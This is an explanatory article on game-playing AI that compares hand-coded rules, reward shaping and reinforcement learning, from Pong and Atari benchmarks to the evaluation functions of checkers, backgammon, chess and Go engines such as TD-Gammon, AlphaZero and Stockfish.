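# Hand-Designed Rules, Reward Shaping and Learned Policies in Game-Playing Agents

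## What separates a hand-designed rule from a learned policy, and where does reward fit in?

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses what to do next. Since the 1950s, programmers have built such agents in two ways. Some use what they know of the game to choose the instructions, formulas and numbers that the agent plays by, each of which is a hand-designed rule. Others write a program that starts out playing badly and improves with experience, often by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Reward shaping lies between the two, because a person adds hints to the reward but the program still has to learn how to play. Researchers have compared these approaches on checkers, backgammon, chess, Go, Tetris and dozens of video games. The comparison bears on two wider problems, specification (how to tell a machine what one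 wants) and generalisation (whether its behaviour still works when its surroundings change).

The Atari version of Pong is simple enough to illustrate all of these terms. A built-in opponent moves the left paddle and the agent moves the right one, batting a ball back and forth. A side scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins, so the agent's final margin runs from −21 to +21. Researchers usually run the game through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play old Atari games.

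### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next. In Pong, that means the positions of the ball and both paddles, and the ball's velocity. A single image of the screen is not a full state because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so many agents receive several successive frames stacked together. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes this practice along with other standard preprocessing. An *action* is one choice the agent can make. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE, lists six for Pong, though in effect the paddle can only go up, go down or stay put. A *policy* is whatever maps the situation the agent observes to the action it takes.

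The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action. In Pong, it is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise. Nearly all of these rewards are 0. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controller that won three games 21:0 in 3,358, 4,014 and 5,039 actions, an average of one non-zero reward every 160 to 240 actions. Rewards this rare are called *sparse*, and they make learning hard because the stroke that won the point came many actions before the reward.

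An RL agent therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 20 steps from now is worth about 0.82 points, and one earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37.

An *evaluation function* scores how good a position is. One for Pong might give a high score when the ball is heading for a corner that the opponent's paddle cannot reach in time. It would probably use *features*, measured properties of the position such as the vertical gap between ball and paddle. *Search* means trying out moves in a simulation before making one. A Pong program could compute where the ball would go from each possible point of contact, then pick the best. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies or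 earlier versions of itself, which in Pong would mean having the same network control both paddles. The usual Atari set-up does not use self-play because its opponent is a fixed program.

### Three ways to play Pong

A complete policy for Pong fits in two lines:

- If the ball is above the middle of the paddle, move up.
- If the ball is below the middle of the paddle, move down.

The rule doesn't use points or rewards. Its designer knew that missing the ball loses the point, and turned that knowledge directly into movement. Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, built a more careful version of the same idea. Their controller keeps the distance between paddle and ball at zero, through four nested levels that end in the rate of button presses. They set every adjustable strength to 1 and did no training. Over 500 games it won by five or six points on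 average, with a best margin of 18. Those games used frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for several frames. Without it, the controller won every game 21:0. Presumably frame skipping hurts a rule that relies on constant small corrections, because the rule can then correct only every few frames.

The second agent starts from the score alone. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published a short training program of this kind for Pong. Its network takes an 80 × 80 picture, passes it through 200 hidden units and puts out the probability of moving up. That makes about 1.28 million weights, all random at the start. The program plays a batch of games, drawing each move at random according to the network's probabilities, and then changes the weights θ in the direction

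Σ<sub>t</sub> G<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>),

where π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. In words, moves that came before a won point become more likely and moves that came before a lost point become less likely. This is crude. A good return early in a lost rally counts against the agent, and only over thousands of points do such errors average out. The formula contains nothing about balls or paddles. If someone shuffled the 6,400 inputs into a fixed random order, a person could no longer play from the picture, while a network of this fully connected type would learn just as well.

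The same network could also receive a bonus of 0.01 for every step on which the paddle is level with the ball. It would then get feedback almost at once instead of after a couple of hundred actions, and it should learn to follow the ball much sooner. But this puts the designer's rule back in through the reward, and the bonus is larger than it looks. With γ = 0.99, a steady 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as winning a point. In a game of 3,358 actions, the bonuses could total 33.6, against 21 for a perfect win. An agent could then do better by prolonging rallies than by ending them. Potential-based shaping removes this conflict by rewarding only changes in a score attached to each state.

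### Where human knowledge gets in

None of these agents is purely designed or purely learned. Even for the score-only network, people chose the 80 × 80 input pictures and the discount factor. Human knowledge can enter an agent in seven places: its inputs and features, its weights, the policy itself, the search, the reward, the training games or demonstrations, and the choice of actions.

Hand-designed inputs can handle much of a game-playing agent's task. Gulrez and Mansell's controller never deals with raw pixels, since a standard image-processing routine finds the ball and the paddle. Hand-designed features can also replace a deep network. Machado and colleagues describe a method that applies learned weights to a large set of such visual features, called Blob-PROST. It scores action a in state s as q(s, a) = θ<sup>⊤</sup>φ(s, a), where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights.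 In several Atari games, it performed comparably to DQN, the deep network that first made Atari a showcase for RL. In older chess programs, people set such weights themselves, for example by counting a queen as nine pawns.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used both policy and search. It combined tree search with position scores crafted by human experts, and it took some opening and endgame moves straight from a database (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019, *Leveling the Playing Field*). A reward can contain hints even when nobody thinks of it as shaped. Many Atari agents train on games that end at the first lost life. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) count this as game-specific knowledge because it can teach the agent to avoid dying.

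Human knowledge also enters a learned policy through its training games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from professional games as well as from self-play. Even without demonstrations, someone still chooses the opponent. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a Pong network that played against a hand-written opponent, which followed the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. After 10,000 training iterations, the network still could not score more than 15 points. When the opponent always followed the ball, the network seemed to learn to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

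The choice of actions is easy to overlook, but it can affect how fast an agent learns. In *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent chooses where on the paddle to meet the ball, from 8 pixels below the centre to 8 above, instead of choosing between up and down. It then uses separately built models of the ball and the paddle to carry out the stroke. This agent reached a score of 9.3, which the paper takes as human level, after about 0.6 million frames, roughly a tenth of what an ordinary deep RL system needed. A version without the aiming actions learned no faster than deep RL, so the gain came from the new actions and the models behind them.

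The table sets out who supplies each part in four common designs.

| Part | Fully rule-based agent | Hand-chosen features, learned weights | Network with a shaped reward | Self-play on wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and features | Person | Person | Person picks the inputs; training forms the features | Person encodes the board; training forms the features |
| Weights | Person, if there are any | Training | Training | Training |
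| Policy | Person | Usually "take the action with the best score" | Training | Training, often with search on top |
| Search | Person, if there is any | Person, if there is any | Usually none | Person writes the method; training guides it |
| Reward | None needed | The game | The game, plus a person's bonus | The game's result |
| Training games | None needed | Person picks opponents or examples | Person picks opponents or levels | The agent's own games |
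| Actions | The game's, or a person's selection | The game's, or a person's selection | The game's, or a person's selection | The game's legal moves |

Even the last column involves some human design. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games, and DeepMind presented it as learning from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that description. According to Canaan and colleagues, he argued that people had built the tree search into the system and that it could not handle variations of Go without further training.

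Zhao and colleagues' controller does not fit any column well. A large language model watches Pong, writes its guesses about the physics in a plain-language rulebook, translates them into code, and revises both when a prediction fails. It first guessed that the paddle had four bands, none of which would return the ball level. When a ball struck the centre and came back level, the model replaced the bands with a formula, and after further contacts it replaced the formula with a lopsided set of bands. Like a rule-based agent, the finished controller is readable code (a programmatic policy) and plays without consulting the language model. But the model, not a person, wrote the rules and corrected them from experience. For an agent like this, "do rules beat learning?" has no clear answer until someone specifies which part of the agent they mean.

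### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The same controller is hard to compare fairly with RL methods. It needed 9,504 frames of Pong to reach a perfect score. EfficientZero, an RL method designed to learn from little data, used 400,000 frames, about 42 times as many, to reach 20.1. Rainbow, another RL algorithm, used 200 million, about 21,000 times as many, to reach 20.9. But these counts leave out prior knowledge. The language model had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it received its first frame, while the RL networks began with random weights. That knowledge was not enough on its own, since the same model scored −19, barely better than random play, when Zhao and colleagues ran it frame by frame without a rulebook.

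Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest between a human and a machine can be unfair: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology, and common sense. They conclude that a completely fair match is impossible unless the machine is practically human. Comparing two programs is easier, and five conditions matter most.

Both agents should have the same inputs. A rule that receives the ball's coordinates doesn't have to find the ball on the screen. Both should also have the same amount of experience, measured in the same units. Counting games played is misleading because, in many games, a better player lasts longer and so gets more data from each one. Machado and colleagues recommend counting frames, including skipped ones. If each action is held for four frames, 100,000 environment steps equal 400,000 frames, and authors quote both figures. The customary 200 million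 frames amount to about 38 days of continuous play.

Computing power is the third condition. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated in 2019 that training one agent on one Atari game took about a week on a single graphics processor, while Gulrez and Mansell's controller could play immediately. Human labour is the fourth, and authors seldom measure it. Gulrez and Mansell's results table gives "0" for training frames but has no column for hours of design. RL papers likewise rarely report the hours spent adjusting settings.

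Test conditions can greatly change an agent's score. The ALE was originally deterministic, so the same button presses always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues exploited this with an algorithm they called the Brute, which looks for a good sequence of presses and replays it. They then added "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. In Asterix, the Brute fell from 6,909 points to 308, while DQN fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, because DQN had learned to respond to the screen rather than memorise a sequence. According to the Farama Foundation, one current version of Pong uses sticky actions at 0.25 and another turns them off. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions, the full set of 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives. Its median score across games, as a share of the human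 world record, dropped from 4.20% to 2.61%, a loss nearly as large as the whole gain from DQN to Rainbow.

### Two measures of strength

For games between two players the usual measure is Elo, a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and B has R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting half, is

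E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the speed of adjustment. With K = 20, a player who is 200 points ahead gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by games. A program that has played only its own earlier versions can therefore gain many rating points without anyone knowing how it would do against other opponents.

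Atari games have no common pool of opponents, and their scores use wildly different scales. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random).

Normalized scores set random play at 0 and a human reference player at 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference values for Pong as −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. The next table uses these values to normalize the Pong results above, although those results were obtained under different test conditions.

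| Pong player | Score | Training frames | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no rulebook | −19 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gulrez and Mansell's controller, average with frame skipping | 5 to 6 | 0 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Human reference | 14.6 | – | 1.00 |
| EfficientZero | 20.1 | 400,000 | 1.16 |
| Rainbow | 20.9 | 200 million | 1.18 |
| Zhao and colleagues' controller | 21 | 9,504 | 1.18 |

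The scale depends heavily on which human score counts as 1. With the ball-games paper's figure of 9.3, a perfect Pong score becomes 1.39 instead of 1.18. The maximum also differs from game to game. No agent can pass 1.18 in Pong, but Gulrez and Mansell's best Breakout score, 862, comes to about 30 because the reference human scored only 30.5 points. A few games like Breakout can dominate an average, so authors often also report the median or a capped average that counts anything above 1 as 1. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) explains all three measures.

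A score above 1 is weak evidence of superhuman play. Toromanoff and colleagues put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 44, compared with 2 for Rainbow. They proposed using the record as the new upper reference, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) adopts a version of that measure. The change matters little in Pong, where the record is the maximum score of 21, which several agents already reach. In most other Atari games, it lowers Rainbow's score from twice the human level to a few per cent of the record.

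## How did learned evaluation replace hand-tuned evaluation in board games?

Board games allow a cleaner comparison of hand-designed and learned methods than Atari does. A chess or checkers program usually has one part that looks ahead and another that scores positions, so a programmer can replace the scoring without changing the rest. Researchers have tested learned scoring this way since the 1950s, when it produced amateur-level play in checkers. By 2023, Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, had replaced all its hand-tuned scoring with learned scoring.

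### Shannon's scheme and Samuel's learner

Claude Shannon described the two-part design in 1950. A chess program would try each of its moves, each reply, and so on to some depth, and then score the positions it had reached. It would then work backwards from those scores, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for that player, a method called *minimax* search. Programmers later sped it up with *alpha-beta* search, which skips branches that cannot change the result.

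Shannon's sample evaluation function was

f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(D − D′ + S − S′ + I − I′) + 0.1(M − M′).

In Shannon's chess formula, K, Q, R, B, N and P count each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and a prime marks the opponent's count. D, S and I count weak pawns (doubled, backward and isolated), and M counts legal moves. A player who is a knight ahead but has two extra doubled pawns and five fewer moves gets 3 for the knight, minus 1 for the pawns and 0.5 for the moves, which is an advantage of 1.5 pawns. The piece values were already conventional among chess players, and Shannon offered the weights of 0.5 for each weak pawn and 0.1 for each legal move as rough estimates. Engine programmers continued to set weights by hand for decades. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and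 Buro, 2004) describes how they repeatedly adjusted the weights and played many games against other programs to test whether a change had helped.

Arthur Samuel of IBM wanted his checkers program to find its own weights. The program, which he described in 1959, scored positions with a weighted sum of features. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that seemed to contribute least. One copy of the program adjusted its weights as it played against a second copy with fixed weights. When the first copy won, the second adopted the first's weights.

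Samuel's checkers program scored a position, waited until each side had moved, and then searched ahead from the new position. If the search gave a better score than the earlier estimate, the estimate had probably been too low, and the program adjusted its weights to correct it. Samuel fixed the weight for having more pieces and let the others vary. Otherwise, the program could have made its scores agree by giving every position a zero, which would not have helped it choose moves. However, Veness, Silver and colleagues point out in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* that the fixed weight tied the evaluation to material instead of to winning.

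Samuel's checkers program reached amateur level. It became famous in the early 1960s for winning one exhibition game against a human player, Robert Nealey, and many people wrongly concluded that computers had solved checkers. In the late 1970s, a program from Duke University beat Samuel's program in a short match.

### Temporal-difference learning, step by step

In 1988, Richard Sutton turned Samuel's comparison into a general method, *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. (Sutton later cited the history of game programs as evidence that general methods overtake human knowledge.) The usual version, TD(λ), works like this:

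1. The program scores the current position. Call the score Y<sub>t</sub>.
2. Play continues, and the program scores the next position, Y<sub>t+1</sub>.
3. The difference Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub> counts as an error in the earlier score, because the later position is closer to the end and should be easier to judge.
4. The program changes its weights to reduce that error. It also corrects the scores of still earlier positions, by an amount that shrinks by a factor λ for each step back.
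5. At the end of the game, the actual result z takes the place of Y<sub>t+1</sub>.

In symbols, the change in the weights w is

Δw = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub>,

where α is a small learning rate and ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub> measures how much each weight affected the score of position k. For a weighted sum, that is just the list of feature values.

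Suppose a checkers program uses two features, its lead in checkers and its lead in available moves, with weights 0.2 and 0.1. In the first position it leads by one checker and two moves, so it predicts 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, on a scale where a win is 1. In the second it leads by two checkers and one move, so it predicts 0.5. Then the opponent resigns, so z = 1 and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the second position counts in full and the first counts half, which gives (2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (2.5, 2). With α = 0.02, the weights change by 0.02 × 0.5 × (2.5, 2) = (0.025, 0.02), to 0.225 and 0.12. The program would now score the second position 0.57 and the first 0.465, both closer to 1 than before.

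With λ = 0, the correction would use only the second position. With λ = 1, it would use both in full, and over a whole game each prediction would move directly towards the final result. When a program learns from the result alone, one bad move counts against all the good ones before it, a drawback Karpathy's Pong program also had. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program trained by TD learning, explains why comparing successive scores helps. A blunder makes the score drop suddenly, so the large error is assigned to the blunder and the sound moves are mostly unaffected.

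### TD-Gammon and the case for backgammon

Backgammon does not suit Shannon's scheme because each turn has several hundred branches, compared with perhaps 30 to 40 in chess. There are 21 distinct dice rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each one. A program of the early 1990s could not search many moves ahead, so it had to judge positions accurately with little search.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, compared two ways of training a neural network to play backgammon. Neurogammon, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad, had learned from recorded expert games using hand-designed features. TD-Gammon learned by playing itself, and in the first experiments its only input was the number of checkers at each location. It estimated the probability of each possible outcome and chose the legal play with the best expected result. Because its weights were random at first,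 early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game.

Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed enemy checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units that had never seen an expert game played about as well as Neurogammon, a program that learned from experts. Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes the level reached without built-in knowledge as "fairly strong intermediate".

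It did not yet play at master level. Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which included the chance that an opponent would hit an exposed checker and the chance of escaping from behind a blockade. The table shows how TD-Gammon 1.0 and other programs fared against world-class humans. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated the figures for the older programs.

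| Program | Points per game | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier commercial program | −0.66 | Robertie's estimate |
| BKG, Hans Berliner's program of the 1970s | −0.3 to −0.4 | Robertie's estimate |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | −0.25 | 13 points lost over 51 games |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 | −0.18 | 7 points lost over 38 games |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | −0.03 | 1 point lost over 40 games |

Robertie rated BKG between a very strong intermediate player and a weak advanced one. The network without features was probably somewhat weaker than that, so the features may have been worth 0.1 or 0.2 points per game, though this is a rough inference. The cause of the later gains is also unclear, because version 2.0 had both more training and a two-step search.

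These backgammon results are small samples for a game with dice. In 1979 BKG beat the reigning world champion 7–1 in a short match, yet Berliner's own analysis found that the champion had played better. In 1998 TD-Gammon 3.0 lost a 100-game match to Malcolm Davis by eight points. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the games and thought the program had probably lost because of one doubling blunder. At least in its early versions, TD-Gammon decided when to double the stakes using a 1970s formula that Tesauro had added, rather than learning this through self-play.

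TD-Gammon's effect on human play is better evidence of how well it evaluated positions. For about 30 years, experts had opened a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point next turn. A network trained to imitate the experts of 1990 would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two back checkers higher. It played out both options thousands of times with different dice, and splitting did better. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and slotting nearly disappeared.

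In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair cast doubt on TD learning as the reason for TD-Gammon's success by training a backgammon network without it. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all initially zero. They added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, which played the current champion in pairs of games with the same dice rolls, swapping sides for the second game. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. As the champion improved, they raised the threshold to five out of six and then to seven out of eight.

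After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best networks won about 45%. They judged this to be about the strength of Tesauro's 1992 network, and concluded that that network's success came from self-play and from backgammon itself. Dice force each game into new positions. Draws are impossible, so a program cannot settle into drawing every game against itself. A few lucky rolls can reverse a game until quite late, so even a weak player regularly sees what winning positions look like.

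Tesauro had pointed out several of the same advantages, and added that small changes in a backgammon position usually cause small changes in the chance of winning, which makes the evaluation easier to learn. The hill-climbing experiment shows that a network can reach intermediate level without TD learning. But Pollack and Blair could not compare the two methods directly, because neither Neurogammon nor the program that Tesauro's 1992 network had beaten was available. They also did not claim to have matched the later master-level versions.

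### The same engine with two sets of weights

Chess has no dice, and one overlooked capture can ruin a position that looks excellent, so learning had to work together with search. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver combined the two in *KnightCap*, using a method they called TDLeaf(λ).

Suppose the program can make two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the program then has two answers to each reply. The evaluation function scores the eight final positions 3, −9, −5, −6, 4, 2, −9 and 5. On its last turn, the program would choose the higher score in each pair, which gives 3, −5, 4 and 5. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to the lower score, so the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 4. The program therefore plays the second move. Its score of 4 comes from one final position, so TDLeaf applies the TD update to that position's features rather than to those of the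 current board position.

KnightCap began with sensible piece values and every other weight at zero. It then played people and programs on a free internet chess server. Over three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, the level of a decent club player, to 2150, the level of a human master. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.95 per game. Two further experiments showed how much the starting weights and the opponents mattered.

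| Starting weights | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values, the rest zero | People and programs online | 308 | 1650 to 2150 |
| Every weight equal to one pawn | People and programs online | More than 1,000 | 1250 to about 1550 |
| Piece values, the rest zero | Itself | 600 | Scored 11% against the version that learned online |

A score of 11% corresponds to a deficit of about 360 rating points. Baxter and colleagues attributed the low score to repetition, because a deterministic program that plays itself keeps producing much the same game. Online opponents led KnightCap into positions it misjudged, and it faced stronger opponents as it improved, since people on the server preferred to play others near their own level.

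KnightCap played perhaps 50 to 100 rating points worse with hand-coded weights than with learned ones, a small gap given that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 50. When learning started from the hand-coded weights, its rating peaked at 2632, compared with 2575 when it started from piece values alone. These figures were noisy too, but the hand-coded weights were possibly a useful starting point. Neither set of weights could make up for KnightCap's slow search. The program eventually had 5,872 features and easily beat Crafty, a leading free engine, when Crafty was limited to the same search depth, but it lost badly to faster programs without that limit.

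Checkers was a harder test, because a program with hand-tuned weights had already won a world title. Chinook, by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta, combined alpha-beta search with what *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a hand-crafted evaluation function. It also looked up the exact result of every position with eight or fewer pieces. In 1992 it lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, winning two games to his four. *Learning to Play* reports that in one game Tinsley chose the only plan that could beat Chinook, and apparently saw the win 64 moves ahead. Their 1994 rematch stood at six draws when Tinsley withdrew because of ill health, and the title passed to Chinook.

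Chinook's team had spent five years tuning its weights by hand. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001), in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, trained a new set by TD learning and found that it could compete with the hand-tuned set. Gomboc (2004), in *Tuning Evaluation Functions by Maximizing Concordance*, describes the learned weights as performing equally well, and adds that training worked best when the program searched as much as it would in real games. According to Veness and colleagues, the researchers helped the training by fixing the values of ordinary checkers and kings, which are the most important weights. Even so, training had matched five years of expert tuning, which many game programmers had doubted it could do.

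Gomboc got a similar result in chess by using human judgements of positions instead of self-play. Published grandmaster games often carry symbols meaning "White is winning" or "Black has an edge". Gomboc compared how the chess program Crafty and the annotators ranked pairs of positions, using a statistic called Kendall's τ, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of all possible pairs. Across 649,698 positions, Crafty's τ rose from 0.21 with a one-move search to 0.58 at a depth of seven, so agreement with the annotators did track better play. Gomboc then adjusted eleven of Crafty's weights to raise τ. Crafty played as well with the new weights as with the hand-tuned ones.

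### Deep Blue and the limits of hand-made features

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, is the best-known success of hand-built evaluation. Its chips recognised about 8,000 board patterns, and its builders set most of their values by hand with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

Gomboc and colleagues recount that as early as 1987, the makers of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, fitted the program's weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that choosing the grandmaster's move more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better chess. Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov is weak evidence about hand-set weights in particular, because he never played a version with trained ones. Six games were also too few to establish who was stronger.

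In 2009, Veness and colleagues replaced the expert starting values with small random weights. Their chess program, Meep, had 1,812 hand-designed features and learned only by playing itself. KnightCap's method learned from one position per search and took its target from later in the game, so the target's quality depended on the moves both sides had played. Meep's new method, TreeStrap, moved the score of every position in the search tree towards the value the search had found for it. This provided far more data from each move and trained the program to evaluate the strange positions that a search has to score but no sensible player would reach.

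In a tournament of about 16,000 games, TreeStrap with alpha-beta search reached a rating of 2157, on a scale where the untrained program was rated 250. KnightCap's method reached only 1068 under the same self-play training. Repetitive games therefore can't be the whole reason KnightCap had failed to learn from self-play, although Meep did use a small book of openings to vary its games. Meep played at master level against people online, and its list of features was the only part of the evaluation still built by hand.

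### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

David Silver, one of Meep's creators, later led the work on AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero (2017) no longer needed a list of Go features. Its network took the recent board positions as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate v of who would win.

It used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising moves more deeply than others. Each of 1,600 simulations per turn starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

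Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result so far of move a in position s. P is the probability the network gave it, N(s) and N(s, a) count visits, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1 and the position has had 36 visits. A move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and 30 visits scores 0.54. One with Q = 0.4, P = 0.3 and only 5 visits scores 0.70, so the search tries it next even though its average is lower. When the simulations finish, the visit counts give improved move probabilities π. The network then learns from its games by reducing the loss

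(z − v)² − π<sup>⊤</sup> log p + k‖θ‖²,

where z is the result, p the network's own move probabilities, θ its weights, and the last term discourages large weights. Samuel's idea is still recognisable here, since the search corrects the judgement that guided it.

After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on recorded human games, most of them between strong amateurs. The self-taught network played better even though it was worse at predicting human moves, much as the Deep Thought team's experience would suggest. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 in DeepMind's own pool, but its network was rated only 3,055 without search. More than 2,000 points therefore depended on search, which people had programmed. Researchers later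 found odd strategies that beat strong Go programs of this type.

DeepMind also supplied a perfect simulator of the rules for the search, a way to encode the board, and a network suited to grids. For Go, it built in the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

AlphaZero no longer relied on the symmetries of the Go board, because chess lacks them, and it learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm. It still received each game's rules, an encoding of positions and moves, and a noise setting matched to the typical number of legal moves. It used no human games, opening book or piece values. In chess it surpassed Stockfish after about four hours of training on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

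At the time, Stockfish's evaluation was entirely hand-written. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57.5%, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so the learned evaluation evidently made up for a thousandfold difference in search speed. However, AlphaZero's network ran on special chips that would not have helped Stockfish. Unlike the KnightCap and Chinook experiments, the match also did not isolate the effect of the evaluation, because the two programs searched differently.

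### How Stockfish lost its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers provided the missing comparison by changing the engine's evaluation while keeping its search. They had refined the old evaluation for years, with terms for pawn structure, king safety, mobility and many other features. Volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest, a testing system that plays thousands of fast games between versions of the engine with and without each proposed change.

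In the 1990s, Baxter and colleagues argued that neural networks score positions too slowly to be used with deep search. In 2018, Yu Nasu introduced a method for shogi that got around this problem, called NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"). Hisayori Noda adapted it to Stockfish.

Each input to the first Stockfish network is a fact such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". There are about 41,000 such facts for each side (64 king squares × 10 kinds of other piece × 64 squares for that piece). At most 30 are true at once, because a board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each true fact contributes a list of 256 numbers, and the first layer adds these lists together.

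That sum makes the network fast. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one, instead of adding up all 30 again. A capture requires one more subtraction. The engine recalculates the full sum only when a king moves, and then only for that king's side. It keeps one sum from each player's viewpoint, joins them into 512 numbers, and passes these through two layers of 32 units each to get a score. This last step takes about 17,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do very quickly with whole numbers.

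The first networks learned from Stockfish itself. Developers had the engine score millions of positions using its hand-written evaluation and a search of moderate depth, then trained the network to predict those scores. The network could surpass the hand-written evaluation because it learned to estimate the result of the search without doing it. Veness and colleagues had given the reasoning for Meep. If an evaluation matches the results of a search to depth D, then searching k moves deep with it is equivalent to searching k + D deep with the old one. A network only approximates those results, but an imperfect approximation can still be an improvement.

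Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020 and gained over 80 Elo points, for an expected score of about 61% against its former self, even though it examined fewer positions per second. The network had learned from scores that contained human chess knowledge. The old evaluation still handled very one-sided positions, where speed mattered more than precision. Later networks learned partly from games by Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that re-created AlphaZero's method and had never used hand-written chess scores.

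In July 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the engine's code. Removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points, or roughly three points in every thousand games. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. Accounts disagree about this, but Stockfish 16 came out at the end of June 2023, before the deletion.

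### What people still design

The search in Stockfish remains largely hand-designed. It is still a form of alpha-beta, with many rules about which moves deserve attention:

- *Null-move pruning* lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the position is still good enough after that, the engine stops examining it.
- *Late-move reductions* give less depth to moves that come late in the engine's list, and search them again properly if they turn out well.
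- *Futility pruning* skips quiet moves near the end of a search when the score is too low for them to rescue it.
- *Quiescence search* continues through captures, so that the engine does not score a position in the middle of an exchange.

People invented these rules and wrote the formulas, but Fishtest tunes many of the constants automatically, so even here people chose few of the exact numbers by their own judgment about chess.

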